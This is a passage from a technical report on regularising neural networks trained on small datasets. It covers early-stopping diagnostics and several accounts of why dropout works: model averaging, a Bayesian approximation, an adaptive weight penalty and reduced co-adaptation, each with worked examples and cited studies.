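It then measures the validation loss of w̄ and applies patience to that loss. Training continues from w, so the average doesn't affect the next step. The loss curve for w̄ is also much smoother, so a chance fluctuation is less likely to halt training.

### Telling a temporary rise from a lasting one

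The validation curve alone can't show whether a rise will reverse, but training error helps to rule out some cases. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used 20% wrong labels, only convolutional networks wide enough to fit the training set had a second fall within 4,000 epochs. A second fall is therefore unlikely if training error has levelled off well above zero. Training error near zero isn't enough to predict whether one will occur, as Kubo and colleagues' smaller networks show.

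Validation accuracy distinguishes grokking from ordinary overfitting more clearly than validation loss does. A network that overfits has usually learned something useful before it gets worse, so its accuracy is well above chance. In the division example, accuracy stayed at chance for almost the entire wait before the network generalized. When validation loss rises but accuracy holds steady, overconfidence is a likelier cause than either grokking or ordinary overfitting.

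Two more checks use checkpoints the user may already have saved. The first is to average their weights and see whether the averaged network's validation score is still improving. If it is, longer training is still useful, even though the latest checkpoint looks worse. The second is to fit a linear probe to the last hidden layer of each checkpoint, using the training labels, and score it on the validation set. If the probe keeps improving while the network gets worse, this suggests a problem in the last layer, which the user can refit. If the probe also gets worse, the hidden layers are probably deteriorating, and longer training is harder to justify.

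With a small validation set, an apparent second fall in validation error may be due to chance. Repeating the run with new starting weights and a different split shows whether the fall returns at about the same point in training. For a small network, it takes little computing time to continue a few of these runs for ten or a hundred times as long as the patience setting would allow, and this is the only direct way to find out whether validation error falls again within that time.

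## Dropout as the averaging of many thinned networks

Early stopping selects one of the many networks that a training run passes through. Dropout instead changes the run, by removing randomly chosen units at each step and training only the rest. The paper that introduced it, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), gave two explanations for why this reduces overfitting. The first (covered in the next section) is that units learn more useful features when they can't depend on particular other units being present. The second is that dropout trains a vast number of smaller networks at once and averages their predictions with little computation.

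If dropout really gave the average of millions of networks with the computation needed for one, it would suit small datasets well, because averaging reduces variance, which tends to be high when data are scarce.

### The procedure

The standard description comes from Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*. The user picks a retention probability p, which is the chance that a unit stays in the network at a given step. The drop rate is 1 − p. For each training example in a batch, the program does the following:

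1. For every unit j in a layer, draw a number r_j that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. These numbers form the mask.
2. Multiply each unit's output y_j by its mask value, so that ỹ_j = r_j y_j.
3. Pass the results to the next layer, where unit i computes z_i = Σ_j w_ij ỹ_j + b_i and outputs f(z_i). Here b_i is the unit's constant and f its nonlinear function. Draw a new mask for that layer and continue to the output, whose units always stay.
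4. Compute the loss and work backwards through the remaining units to find the gradient (backpropagation). Weights into or out of a dropped unit get a gradient of zero from this example.

The part of the network that remains under a given dropout mask is a thinned network. Each example in the batch has its own mask, and so its own thinned network. The program averages the gradients over the batch and updates the weights as usual.

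To make predictions, the program uses the whole network and multiplies the outgoing weights of each droppable unit by p. This weight scaling keeps the average input to each unit the same as in training. Suppose a unit receives outputs of 2, 1, 3 and 4 through weights of 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.25. The full sum is 4, and it falls to 1 if the mask removes the third input. With p = 0.5, the average over all 16 masks is 2, and halving the weights gives 2 every time.

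Srivastava and colleagues usually set p to 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs. To compensate for the dropped units, they advise using at least n/p units in a layer that would work best with n units without dropout. They found that training with dropout typically takes two to three times as long, because the masks make the gradients noisy.

### Dividing by p during training

Most current software does the scaling during training instead. It divides the outputs of the retained units by p,

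ỹ_j = r_j y_j / p

and leaves the weights alone at prediction time. In the example above, the sum with the third input missing becomes 2 instead of 1, and the prediction uses the full sum of 4. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if the user adjusts the starting weights and learning rate. For plain gradient descent, the weights that follow a dropout layer must start at p times their old values and use p² times the old learning rate. With p = 0.5, that means half the starting weights and a quarter of the learning rate.

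Both forms require dropout to be off for ordinary predictions, including those on the validation set. The reported training loss usually comes from thinned networks, while the validation loss comes from the whole network. The training loss can therefore be higher than the validation loss, and comparing the two understates the generalisation gap.

The letter p often causes mistakes because its meaning varies. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the chance of keeping a unit, but Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, use it for the chance of dropping one, as does PyTorch's dropout layer. Even the phrase "dropout probability" can mean the chance of keeping a unit. Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, report a "dropout probability" of 0.8 for the inputs of a network that keeps 80% of them. Someone who copied that number into PyTorch would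 remove 80% of the inputs.

### What the averaging account claims

A network with n droppable units has 2^n possible thinned networks, since each unit is either present or absent. They all use the same weights, so the number of weights to store does not grow. The averaging account of dropout combines three claims about these networks:

1. Training with dropout fits the 2^n thinned networks to the data.
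2. The whole network with scaled weights approximates the average of their predictions.
3. This averaging is the reason for the lower error on new examples.

The claim about weight scaling has the strongest support, and in simple cases it is a theorem.

### Where weight scaling is exact

The theorem concerns a geometric mean, which for four probabilities is the fourth root of their product, whereas the arithmetic mean is a quarter of their sum. Geometric means of class probabilities usually sum to less than one, so the last step is to renormalise them by dividing each by their total.

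Consider a softmax output layer, which turns one number per class, called a logit, into probabilities. If the layer's inputs are x_j and the mask is r, the logit for class c is

z_c(r) = Σ_j w_cj r_j x_j + b_c

and the probability of class c is exp(z_c(r)) / S(r), where S(r) is the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Taking logarithms gives

ln P_c(r) = z_c(r) − ln S(r)

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, with each mask weighted by its probability. Writing G_c for the geometric mean and E for an average over masks,

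ln G_c = E[z_c] − E[ln S]

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are renormalised:

G_c / Σ_k G_k = exp(E[z_c]) / Σ_k exp(E[z_k])

The right-hand side is a softmax applied to the average logits. Because each r_j averages p, the average logit is

E[z_c] = Σ_j p w_cj x_j + b_c

which is what the layer computes after weight scaling. The two predictions are therefore identical. A sigmoid output, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is the two-class case with one of the logits fixed at zero, so the result covers it too.

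For example, a sigmoid unit with inputs (1, 1), weights (2, −1), no bias and p = 0.5 has four equally likely thinned versions.

| Inputs kept | Logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 |

The logits average 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.622. Normalizing the geometric means of the probabilities, 0.542 for class 1 and 0.329 for class 0, gives the same result, since 0.542/(0.542 + 0.329) is also 0.622. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is 0.595. Weight scaling thus gives the exact normalized geometric mean, whereas most people would compute the arithmetic mean.

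The result extends to a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output if dropout applies only to the hidden units, because their values before masking are then the same under every mask. It fails once a masked signal passes through another nonlinear unit. If the unit in the example were a hidden unit that replaces negative sums with zero, its four outputs would be 0, 2, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.75, but weight scaling would give 0.5.

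### How close it comes in deeper networks

Baldi and Sadowski analysed networks in which every hidden unit is a sigmoid. Let N[y_i] be the renormalised geometric mean of unit i's output over all masks. They describe weight scaling with three equations, applied one layer at a time:

E[y_i] ≈ N[y_i]

N[y_i] = σ(E[z_i])

E[z_i] = Σ_j p w_ij E[y_j] + b_i

Only the first is approximate. The second is the theorem above, and the third holds because masks are independent of the outputs they multiply. All of the error in weight scaling therefore comes from treating an arithmetic mean as a geometric one in each layer. If a unit's output has mean E and variance V across masks, they estimate the difference as

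E − N ≈ V(1 − 2E) / (1 − 2V)

The error is small if the unit's output barely changes from mask to mask, or if its mean is near 0.5. In the worked example, V is 0.054 and the formula gives a difference of magnitude 0.011, while the true magnitude is 0.027. The formula leaves out higher-order terms, which matter here because the four probabilities are far apart.

To check whether errors still build up over many layers, Baldi and Sadowski trained a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, then ran it on a fixed input with 10,000 random masks. The difference between a unit's average output and its output under weight scaling grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. Most units had outputs near zero on any given input, which kept the variance low. Their longer paper, *The Dropout Learning Algorithm* (2014), adds that the approximation errors tend to cancel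 instead of accumulating.

A more direct test is to compute the true average, as Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) did in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, using networks small enough to run under every mask. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units, which replace negative sums with zero. These 20 units give 2^20 thinned networks, or about a million. The researchers used seven two-class tasks: four pairs of handwritten digits, two pairs of forest types, and an artificial problem of telling the inside of a diamond from the outside, with only 100 training points. For each task, they trained 50 networks with different settings and computed the geometric mean of the predictions from all of each network's thinned versions for every test example.

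Weight scaling and the exact geometric mean had very similar test errors, with no statistically significant difference on any task. The geometric and arithmetic means also gave similar test errors, never more than 0.75 percentage points apart, although the relative difference sometimes exceeded 20% on the diamond problem. These comparisons count wrong labels, so they can miss differences in probability, such as that between 0.595 and 0.622 in the worked example, which lead to the same label.

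A network of ordinary size has too many possible masks to enumerate, but a random sample of them gives an estimate of the average. This method, Monte Carlo averaging, runs the network k times with dropout switched on and averages the predictions. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues found that about 50 sampled networks were needed to match the test error of weight scaling. Larger samples did slightly better, but by less than one standard deviation. *Maxout Networks* (2013) compared sampled geometric means with weight scaling in multilayer networks and found a closer match for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. It explains that weight scaling is exact wherever each layer stays within a region where it acts linearly, whichever mask is applied.

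Melis and colleagues accept that weight scaling works but dispute that it does so by approximating an average. They start from the dropout training objective, which is the average over masks of the log probability of the correct answer. If the correct answer in the worked example is class 1, this average is −0.61. The log probability of class 1 is higher under both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities (−0.52) and the scaled network (−0.47). Melis and colleagues prove that the dropout objective is a lower bound for a family of prediction methods that includes the arithmetic and geometric means. Dropout training therefore doesn't single out any one average as the intended model.

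Melis and colleagues then took a trained language model and reduced its drop rates at prediction time only. Cross-entropy on the training text fell steadily, from 2.878 with the full drop rates and a geometric mean to 2.731 with dropout off. They conclude that dropout mainly trains the whole, unmasked network. Because these figures come from the training text, they show which way of predicting fits best, not which generalises best, and Melis and colleagues suggest making the final choice on validation data. But their result weakens the averaging account's inference that a scaled network is accurate because it matches the average of its thinned networks.

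### Most thinned networks are never trained

Dropout does not literally fit 2^n networks, because training samples too few masks. One of the digit classifiers in the 2012 paper had two hidden layers of 800 units, which gives about 10^481 thinned networks even without counting masks on the inputs. It was trained for 3,000 epochs on 60,000 images, so it used at most 180 million masks. The same problem occurs with small datasets. Training on 500 examples for 200 epochs draws 100,000 masks, and a network with only 17 hidden units has more thinned versions than that. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that each thinned network "gets trained very rarely, if at all".

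The claim holds in a weaker form because the thinned networks share weights. With p = 0.5, a weight between two hidden layers is present under a quarter of all masks, so in the 2012 example it would have taken part in about 45 million of the 180 million presentations. Even a thinned network that was never sampled consists of weights trained in other thinned networks. In Baldi and Sadowski's more precise account, dropout performs stochastic gradient descent on the loss averaged over all masks, just as ordinary training in small batches does on the loss averaged over all examples. Dropout can therefore lower the average loss over masks without sampling every mask.

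Dropout's thinned networks share weights, which makes dropout quite different from bagging, the standard method of averaging models trained on random resamples of the data. In bagging, each model has its own weights and trains until it fits its sample. "Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors" (2012) describes dropout as an extreme form of bagging, in which each model trains on a single example and sharing strongly regularises every weight. If that is right, the sharing may account for much of the benefit usually credited to the averaging.

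Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the effect of weight sharing between thinned networks by removing it, using the full MNIST problem. They tried 50 combinations of settings for a dropout network with two hidden layers, and the best reached a test error of 1.06%. With the same settings, they trained 360 separate thinned networks, each with its own weights, a random mask that stayed fixed throughout training, and a random resample of the training images. The geometric mean of the 360 networks' predictions had a test error of 1.66%, or 60 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images than the best dropout network. Even the poorly tuned dropout networks did much better than this average.

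The result suggests that sharing weights regularises the thinned networks in a way that averaging separate ones does not. But Warde-Farley and colleagues point out that 360 networks are very few compared with the 2^n in the dropout average. They also reused the settings chosen for dropout on the separate networks, because tuning a large ensemble takes a lot of computation. Resampling further handicaps the separate networks, since a random resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct images. A fairer comparison might have narrowed the difference.

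### Whether averaging explains the lower error

There seems to be a mathematical reason to prefer averaging. According to the 2012 paper, when weight scaling is exact, the scaled network is guaranteed to give the correct answer a higher log probability than its thinned networks do on average, unless those networks all make identical predictions. In the worked example, the advantage is 0.14 whichever class is correct. A similar guarantee holds for squared error in regression.

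However, the guarantee compares the scaled network only with its own thinned networks, which are missing half their units. It doesn't cover the comparison that matters for overfitting, between the scaled network and a network trained without dropout.

Warde-Farley and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of averaging from those of noise. Training with noise can make a network less sensitive to small disturbances, and dropout might be just a way of adding noise. Their alternative procedure, dropout boosting, draws masks as dropout does and updates only the weights of the current thinned network. But it compares the correct answer with the prediction of the whole ensemble, which weight scaling approximates, rather than with the thinned network's own prediction.

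Dropout trains each thinned network to be correct on its own, while dropout boosting trains only the ensemble to be correct. Suppose the correct answer in the worked example is class 1. The thinned network that keeps only the second input gives class 1 a probability of 0.269, so dropout corrects an error of 0.731. The thinned network that keeps only the first input gives 0.881, so the error is 0.119. Under dropout boosting, the error is 0.378 in both cases, because the ensemble's probability is 0.622.

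Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 50 networks with dropout, 50 with dropout boosting and 50 with neither, using matching settings. Dropout was consistently better than plain training. Dropout boosting was no better than plain training on average, and the small difference between them was well within chance (p > 0.7). The researchers conclude that dropout's noise alone is not enough to produce its benefits, and they take this as support for viewing dropout as a kind of bagging.

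The experiment is also evidence against the simplest version of the averaging account. A network trained by dropout boosting also has 2^n thinned networks, and its training directly improves their average prediction, so it should have generalised well if averaging were enough. Unlike dropout, dropout boosting does not train each thinned network to predict correctly without the others. This explanation is close to the co-adaptation account, and Warde-Farley and colleagues say that the relative importance of the huge ensemble and of units that work well in many combinations "remains an open question".

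The experiment also doesn't rule out every explanation based on noise. Dropout boosting allows individual thinned networks to make large errors as long as those errors balance out, so it exposes the network to noise without training it to give steady predictions. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) studied steadiness directly by treating the thinned networks as "child" models, made by disturbing one parent, and adding a penalty that makes the parent robust to the disturbance. With ordinary labelled data, this penalty could reproduce dropout's performance.

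Another result suggests that dropout does not need to remove units. Srivastava and colleagues replaced the mask with random multipliers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, the same mean and variance as a mask divided by p. These multipliers almost never equal zero, so every unit stays in the network. Over ten runs on MNIST, average test error was 0.95%, compared with 1.08% for ordinary dropout. On CIFAR-10 it was 12.5%, compared with 12.6%. The method can still be described as averaging over many noisy copies of a network, but there are no longer 2^n thinned networks to explain its results.

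All of these comparisons used standard image datasets with tens of thousands of training examples, so they don't show whether averaging matters more when there are only a few hundred.

### The Bayesian reading

A different argument for averaging comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The distribution before seeing any data is the prior, and the data turn it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the examples well. The prediction for a new input x averages over the posterior:

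P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | data) dw

Averaging predictions over the posterior distribution of the weights is attractive for small datasets, because many settings of the weights may fit a few examples equally well and the average takes all of them into account. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for almost any neural network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as its form allows.

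Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout training has the same form as variational inference. Let q be the distribution obtained by taking a fixed matrix of weights M and setting random columns of it to zero, each column surviving with probability p. Variational inference chooses M to minimise

−E_q[ln P(training answers | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where KL measures how far q is from the prior. Drawing one random w for each example estimates the left-hand term, and this is the dropout loss with one mask per example. The right-hand term is approximately a penalty on the squared entries of M, which is weight decay. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore approximately fits q to the posterior of a particular model, a deep Gaussian process. (A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one stacks several of them.)

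The practical result is a measure of uncertainty known as Monte Carlo dropout. The prediction is the Monte Carlo average described above, and the estimated variance is the variance of the sampled outputs plus the variance of the noise in the answers. If five runs give 2.8, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, the prediction is 3.1 and the outputs have a variance of 0.052. Adding a noise variance of 0.04 gives a total of 0.092, or a standard deviation of about 0.3.

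Gal and Ghahramani compared weight scaling with Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. Far beyond the range of the training data, weight scaling gave an implausible prediction with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was also implausible, but the spread of its outputs indicated that the prediction was unreliable.

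Even when viewed as model averaging, dropout is a rough substitute for a full Bayesian average, because it weights thinned networks by the probability of their masks, regardless of how well they fit the data. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two methods on a genetics dataset with 2,932 training examples and 1,014 features. On a score in bits, where higher is better, an ordinary network with early stopping had reached 440 and a Bayesian neural network 623. Their dropout network scored 567, closing roughly 70% of the gap. It had thousands of hidden units, while the Bayesian network had a few tens, so the comparison is between two complete methods rather than two ways of averaging the same network.

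### Objections to the Bayesian reading

The strongest objection is that dropout's uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but the problem can also arise with new data. In the example from the start of the report, the true value is 1 and the readings have a variance of 4. If the prediction is a single weight multiplied by a mask with p = 0.5, the best weight is the average reading, which is close to 1, so the masked prediction is about 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Its standard deviation is about 0.5 whether there are 100 readings or a million, although the standard error of the average falls from 0.2 to 0.002. The spread of a dropout network's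 predictions depends heavily on the drop rate, which users normally choose for accuracy. Later methods learn the rate from the data, but Osband and colleagues note that these come with no guarantee of how fast the approximation improves.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that q puts all its probability on a finite set of points: the fitted weights, and the same weights with some set to zero. In a regression with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 points, and none was the true model, which therefore had a probability of zero. The points are also spread out in the same pattern whatever the posterior looks like, so q's many separate peaks come from the method and are not evidence about the data. This fixed pattern is a more serious fault than the zero probability, since any finite collection of networks, including an ordinary ensemble, has the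 zero-probability problem too.

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identifies a related gap in the mathematics. The usual measure of distance between q and the posterior is not properly defined when q consists of isolated points and the posterior is spread smoothly, so the claim that dropout minimises it has no clear meaning. The paper shows that two ways of repairing the original argument, which Ghahramani co-wrote, lead to the same replacement measure.

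Melis and colleagues raise a doubt that concerns overfitting more directly. If q were only an approximation to the posterior, a more flexible q should improve results by coming closer to it. They argue that for dropout, more flexibility could instead destroy the regularising effect. The crude form of q would then be part of why dropout works, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works by approximating a Bayesian average.

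These objections leave open whether the uncertainty estimates are useful in practice. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested them on datasets of 15, 50 and 150 points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Monte Carlo dropout, with two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15, gave almost the same uncertainty everywhere, so its estimates did not show where the predictions had the least support. This conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's result on the Mauna Loa data. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method, and theirs covered only simple artificial problems.

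They did get better results by combining networks trained from different random starting weights. The uncertainty then grew where data were missing, and its shape was even closer to the Bayesian results when they left out dropout. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, suggests why. Very different settings of the weights can fit the same data, and common variational methods underestimate uncertainty because they explore only the area around one of those settings. Separate training runs can end up at different settings, whereas every thinned network comes from the same one. With 50 examples and a small network, several extra runs take little computing time, and they are a better guide than dropout masks to where data are missing.

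## Dropout as a penalty on weights and on co-adaptation

One explanation of why dropout reduces overfitting is that it averages over thinned networks. Another is that it adds a penalty to the loss, much as weight decay does. In linear regression, this is a form of ridge penalty. In classification, the penalty takes a less familiar form. That form connects it to the older idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which a hidden unit is useful only if particular other units are present.

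### Linear regression

Suppose dropout applies to the inputs of a linear regression, and the program divides the retained inputs by p. The prediction for one example is then

ŷ = Σ_j w_j r_j x_j / p

Each mask value r_j averages p, so ŷ averages Σ_j w_j x_j, the prediction without dropout. Each r_j also has variance p(1 − p), so ŷ has variance ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j x_j² w_j². The average squared error over masks is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance:

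average of (y − ŷ)² = (y − Σ_j w_j x_j)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j x_j² w_j²

With inputs (1, 1) and weights (2, −1), the sum in the last term is 5, so dropout adds 5 to the squared error at p = 0.5 and 1.25 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.5, the four possible masks give predictions of 0, 4, −2 and 2, which have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5, equal to the added error.

Srivastava and colleagues show that, over a whole training set, the dropout penalty on each squared weight is proportional to the sum of that input's squares. Weight decay multiplies every squared weight by the same constant, so its penalty depends on the units of measurement. If a house-price model records floor area in hundreds of square metres instead of square metres, the inputs become 100 times smaller, and the weight must be 100 times larger to give the same predictions. Weight decay then penalises that weight 10,000 times as heavily,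 while the dropout penalty does not change. The two penalties coincide if the user first rescales every input to the same mean square.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the dropout penalty multiplies every least-squares weight by p, regardless of how informative the input is. If the inputs are correlated, the penalty shrinks some combinations of them more than others. For two inputs with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, dropout at p = 0.5 keeps 66% of the least-squares fit along their sum but only 9% along their difference.

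The penalty also grows with the number of examples. In the estimation problem from the start of this report, dropout with p = 0.5 has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 4 when there are four readings and 100 when there are 100 readings. The first penalty halves the error, while the second makes it more than six times as large. A drop rate that suits a small dataset can therefore be too high for a larger one.

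### Logistic regression and rare features

For logistic regression, the loss on one example with label y (0 or 1) and logit z is ln(1 + e^z) − yz. Masks do not change the average of z, so the average of yz also stays the same. Masks raise the average of ln(1 + e^z) because that function curves upwards. This increase is the dropout penalty, and it does not depend on the label.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, approximated the increase by half the curvature of the loss times the variance of the logit. If q_i is the predicted probability of class 1 for example i, the penalty is about

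½ × (1 − p)/p × Σ_i Σ_j q_i(1 − q_i) x_ij² w_j²

Its factors work as follows:

- (1 − p)/p sets the overall strength, which is 0.25 at p = 0.8 and 1 at p = 0.5.
- q_i(1 − q_i) measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99.
- x_ij² is zero whenever feature j is absent from example i, so those examples add nothing to the cost of its weight.
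- w_j² is the same squared weight as in weight decay.

For the inputs (1, 1) and weights (2, −1) at p = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.49 and the exact penalty is 0.43.

The middle two factors explain why dropout only lightly penalizes features that are rare but informative. Suppose a word occurs in three of 100 documents, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 each time. Leaving out the strength and the factor of a half, the penalty on its weight is 0.14w². For a word that occurs in all 100 documents and leaves the model undecided, the penalty is 25w². Weight decay would penalize the two weights equally if they were the same size.

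Wager and colleagues add that dropout favours a rare, informative feature only if, whenever it is present, it combines with other features to give confident predictions. In that sense the penalty encourages a kind of co-adaptation.

They tested the idea in a simulation with 75 training examples and 1,050 features, 1,000 of which were pure noise. The other 50 came in five groups of ten, and each group was active in 4% of examples, or three of the 75. They scaled the features to have the same expected mean square, so that any advantage for dropout would not come from its rescaling effect in linear regression. They set both penalties to roughly their best strengths, which for dropout was a drop rate of 0.9.

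| Accuracy, averaged over 100 runs | L2 penalty (weight decay) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples with active rare features | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| All test examples | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The overall difference is small because 80% of the examples had no active informative feature, and their labels were coin flips. Wager and colleagues built the problem to suit dropout, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real data have this structure. Text may have it, since most words are rare. On six document-classification datasets, dropout training with the approximate penalty beat weight decay by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

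The penalty does not depend on labels, so unlabelled examples can help estimate it. Adding them raised accuracy further on five of the six datasets and lowered it on the other. This approach is useful when labels are scarce but raw text is plentiful.

### A penalty that can fall as weights grow

The approximation becomes unreliable when the masks change the logit a lot. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2015) therefore studies the exact penalty for logistic regression. The table gives this penalty for one example with inputs (1, 1), p = 0.5 and a second weight of 2.

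| First weight | Sum of squared weights | Exact dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.16 |

Raising the first weight from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty because the first input then still contributes to the prediction when the second is dropped. The penalty therefore does not always increase with the size of the weights. When the weights have opposite signs, removing one input can reverse the prediction, and the dropout penalty is much higher than when the signs match, whereas the weight decay penalty is the same in both cases.

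The contrast grows with the weights. The penalty is only 0.17 at weights of (20, 20) but 9.7 at (−20, 20). It is also not convex, since it is 0.35 at both (−20, 0) and (0, 20) but 4.7 halfway between them, at (−10, 10). The sum of the loss and the penalty is still convex, so the penalty's non-convexity does not create extra minima for training to get stuck in.

If only one weight is non-zero, the penalty averaged over the training set can never exceed

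(share of examples containing the feature) × (1 − p) × ln 2

At p = 0.5 this is 0.35 for a feature that is always present and 0.014 for one present in 4% of examples, however large the weight becomes. Helmbold and Long confirm that dropout penalizes the weights of rare features less. But they show that, for a single weight, the exact penalty levels off as predictions become confident, whereas the approximation falls back towards zero.

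These preferences can help or hurt. Helmbold and Long constructed one problem on which dropout with a drop rate of up to 0.5 makes no errors, while weight decay over a wide range of strengths misclassifies at least a seventh of examples. On another, mild weight decay makes no errors, but dropout with a drop rate of a third or more misclassifies at least a third of examples. This second problem has three kinds of example, all in the same class, with inputs (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Equal positive weights classify all three correctly. But when dropout removes the first input, the second input alone gives the wrong class for two of the three kinds. Dropout therefore pushes the second weight down until the model misclassifies the third kind.

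A larger construction has one feature that is right 90% of the time and many weaker ones whose majority vote is always right. With mild weight decay, the model learns this vote. With dropout at p = 0.5, it relies too heavily on the single good feature and makes mistakes once there are more than 125 features. Some problems therefore need features to work together in ways dropout discourages. But Helmbold and Long left out sampling error, so their results describe the bias dropout adds but not how much variance it removes on a small training set.

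### The co-adaptation hypothesis

In ordinary training, the gradient for each weight depends on what all the other units are doing. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a unit may therefore learn to correct the mistakes of particular units, and that these corrections often fail on new examples. Dropout may remove any of the other units, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

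A linear model shows how this could cause overfitting. Suppose two inputs are both 1 in every training example and the correct answer is 1. Weights of (10, −9) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well. On a new example with inputs of 1.1 and 0.9, the first pair predicts 2.9 and the second predicts 1. Dropout at p = 0.5 adds 181 to the squared error of the first pair and 0.5 to that of the second, so it penalizes the pair that depends on cancellation much more heavily. Weight decay also penalizes that pair more in this case, so discouraging co-adaptation is not unique to dropout.

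The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from images of each hidden unit's incoming weights in two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Srivastava and colleagues trained both on MNIST digits, with 256 hidden units each, and used dropout with p = 0.5 in one of them. Most units showed no recognisable pattern in the network trained without dropout, but they seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with it. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, and that this is "probably the main reason why it leads to lower generalization errors".

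The pictures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so the clearer features did not come with better performance. A picture of one unit's incoming weights doesn't show whether its usefulness depends on other units, which is what co-adaptation means. Dropout also lowered the average output of the hidden units from about 2.0 to 0.7, and far fewer of them responded strongly to any one image. That sparsity could have produced the stroke-like features by itself. In restricted Boltzmann machines, another kind of network that the same paper tested, ordinary training produced the sharp, stroke-like features and dropout produced coarser ones.

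Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) replaced pictures with a number in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*. They first showed that with one hidden layer and squared error, dropout on the hidden units adds

((1 − p)/p) Σ_j ‖u_j‖² a_j²

to the average loss. Here a_j² is the mean square of unit j's output over the training set, and ‖u_j‖² is the sum of its squared outgoing weights. This is the linear-regression penalty with hidden units in place of inputs. The difference is that the network learns its hidden units, so it can also lower the penalty by reorganising them. At p = 0.5, a single unit that contributes 2 to the output costs 4. Two identical units that contribute 1 each cost 2, and four that contribute 0.5 each cost 1.

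The penalty thus favours networks whose units contribute equally. Arora and colleagues count a network as co-adapted when a few units dominate its output. For a network with d hidden units and one output, they take the size of each unit's contribution, ψ_j = |u_j| a_j, and compute

φ = Σ_j ψ_j / √(d Σ_j ψ_j²)

φ is 1 when all units contribute equally and 1/√d when only one unit contributes. In networks trained to tell the digit 4 from the digit 7, higher drop rates gave values of φ closer to 1 and a smaller generalisation gap at every width. Training without dropout also kept φ fairly high, so dropout strengthened an existing tendency.

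The measure captures how evenly units contribute, which is not quite the same as whether they depend on one another. Two units that contribute 5 and −5 would score a perfect 1, even though each cancels the other. The experiment also doesn't prove that lower co-adaptation reduced the gap, because the drop rate could have reduced it in some other way.

The penalty can also do very little. Arora and colleagues found that in a deep linear network with a single output, dropout on the hidden units only scales down the least-squares solution. Depth and random masks are therefore not enough to make dropout a useful regulariser.

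### An exact theory of dropout and noise

In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) make the co-adaptation argument more precise. They study a network with one hidden layer that learns from the noisy outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. When the number of inputs is very large, a small set of equations describes the whole course of training exactly.

The incoming weights of each hidden unit consist of a part that matches the teacher and a random part that comes from noise. When the network sums the outputs of its units, the random parts tend to cancel if they are unrelated but reinforce one another if they are similar. Units that always train on the same examples pick up similar noise, and dropout makes them train on different examples some of the time.

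In the main example, with two hidden units and p = 0.68, dropout made the random parts less similar. It also made each unit match the teacher less well, because it received fewer updates. The first effect outweighed the second, so the network's error on new examples fell.

The best retention probability depends on how noisy the answers are. Early in training, with two hidden units, a one-unit teacher and a learning rate of 1, the theory gives these values:

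| Variance of the noise in the answers | Best p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.34 |

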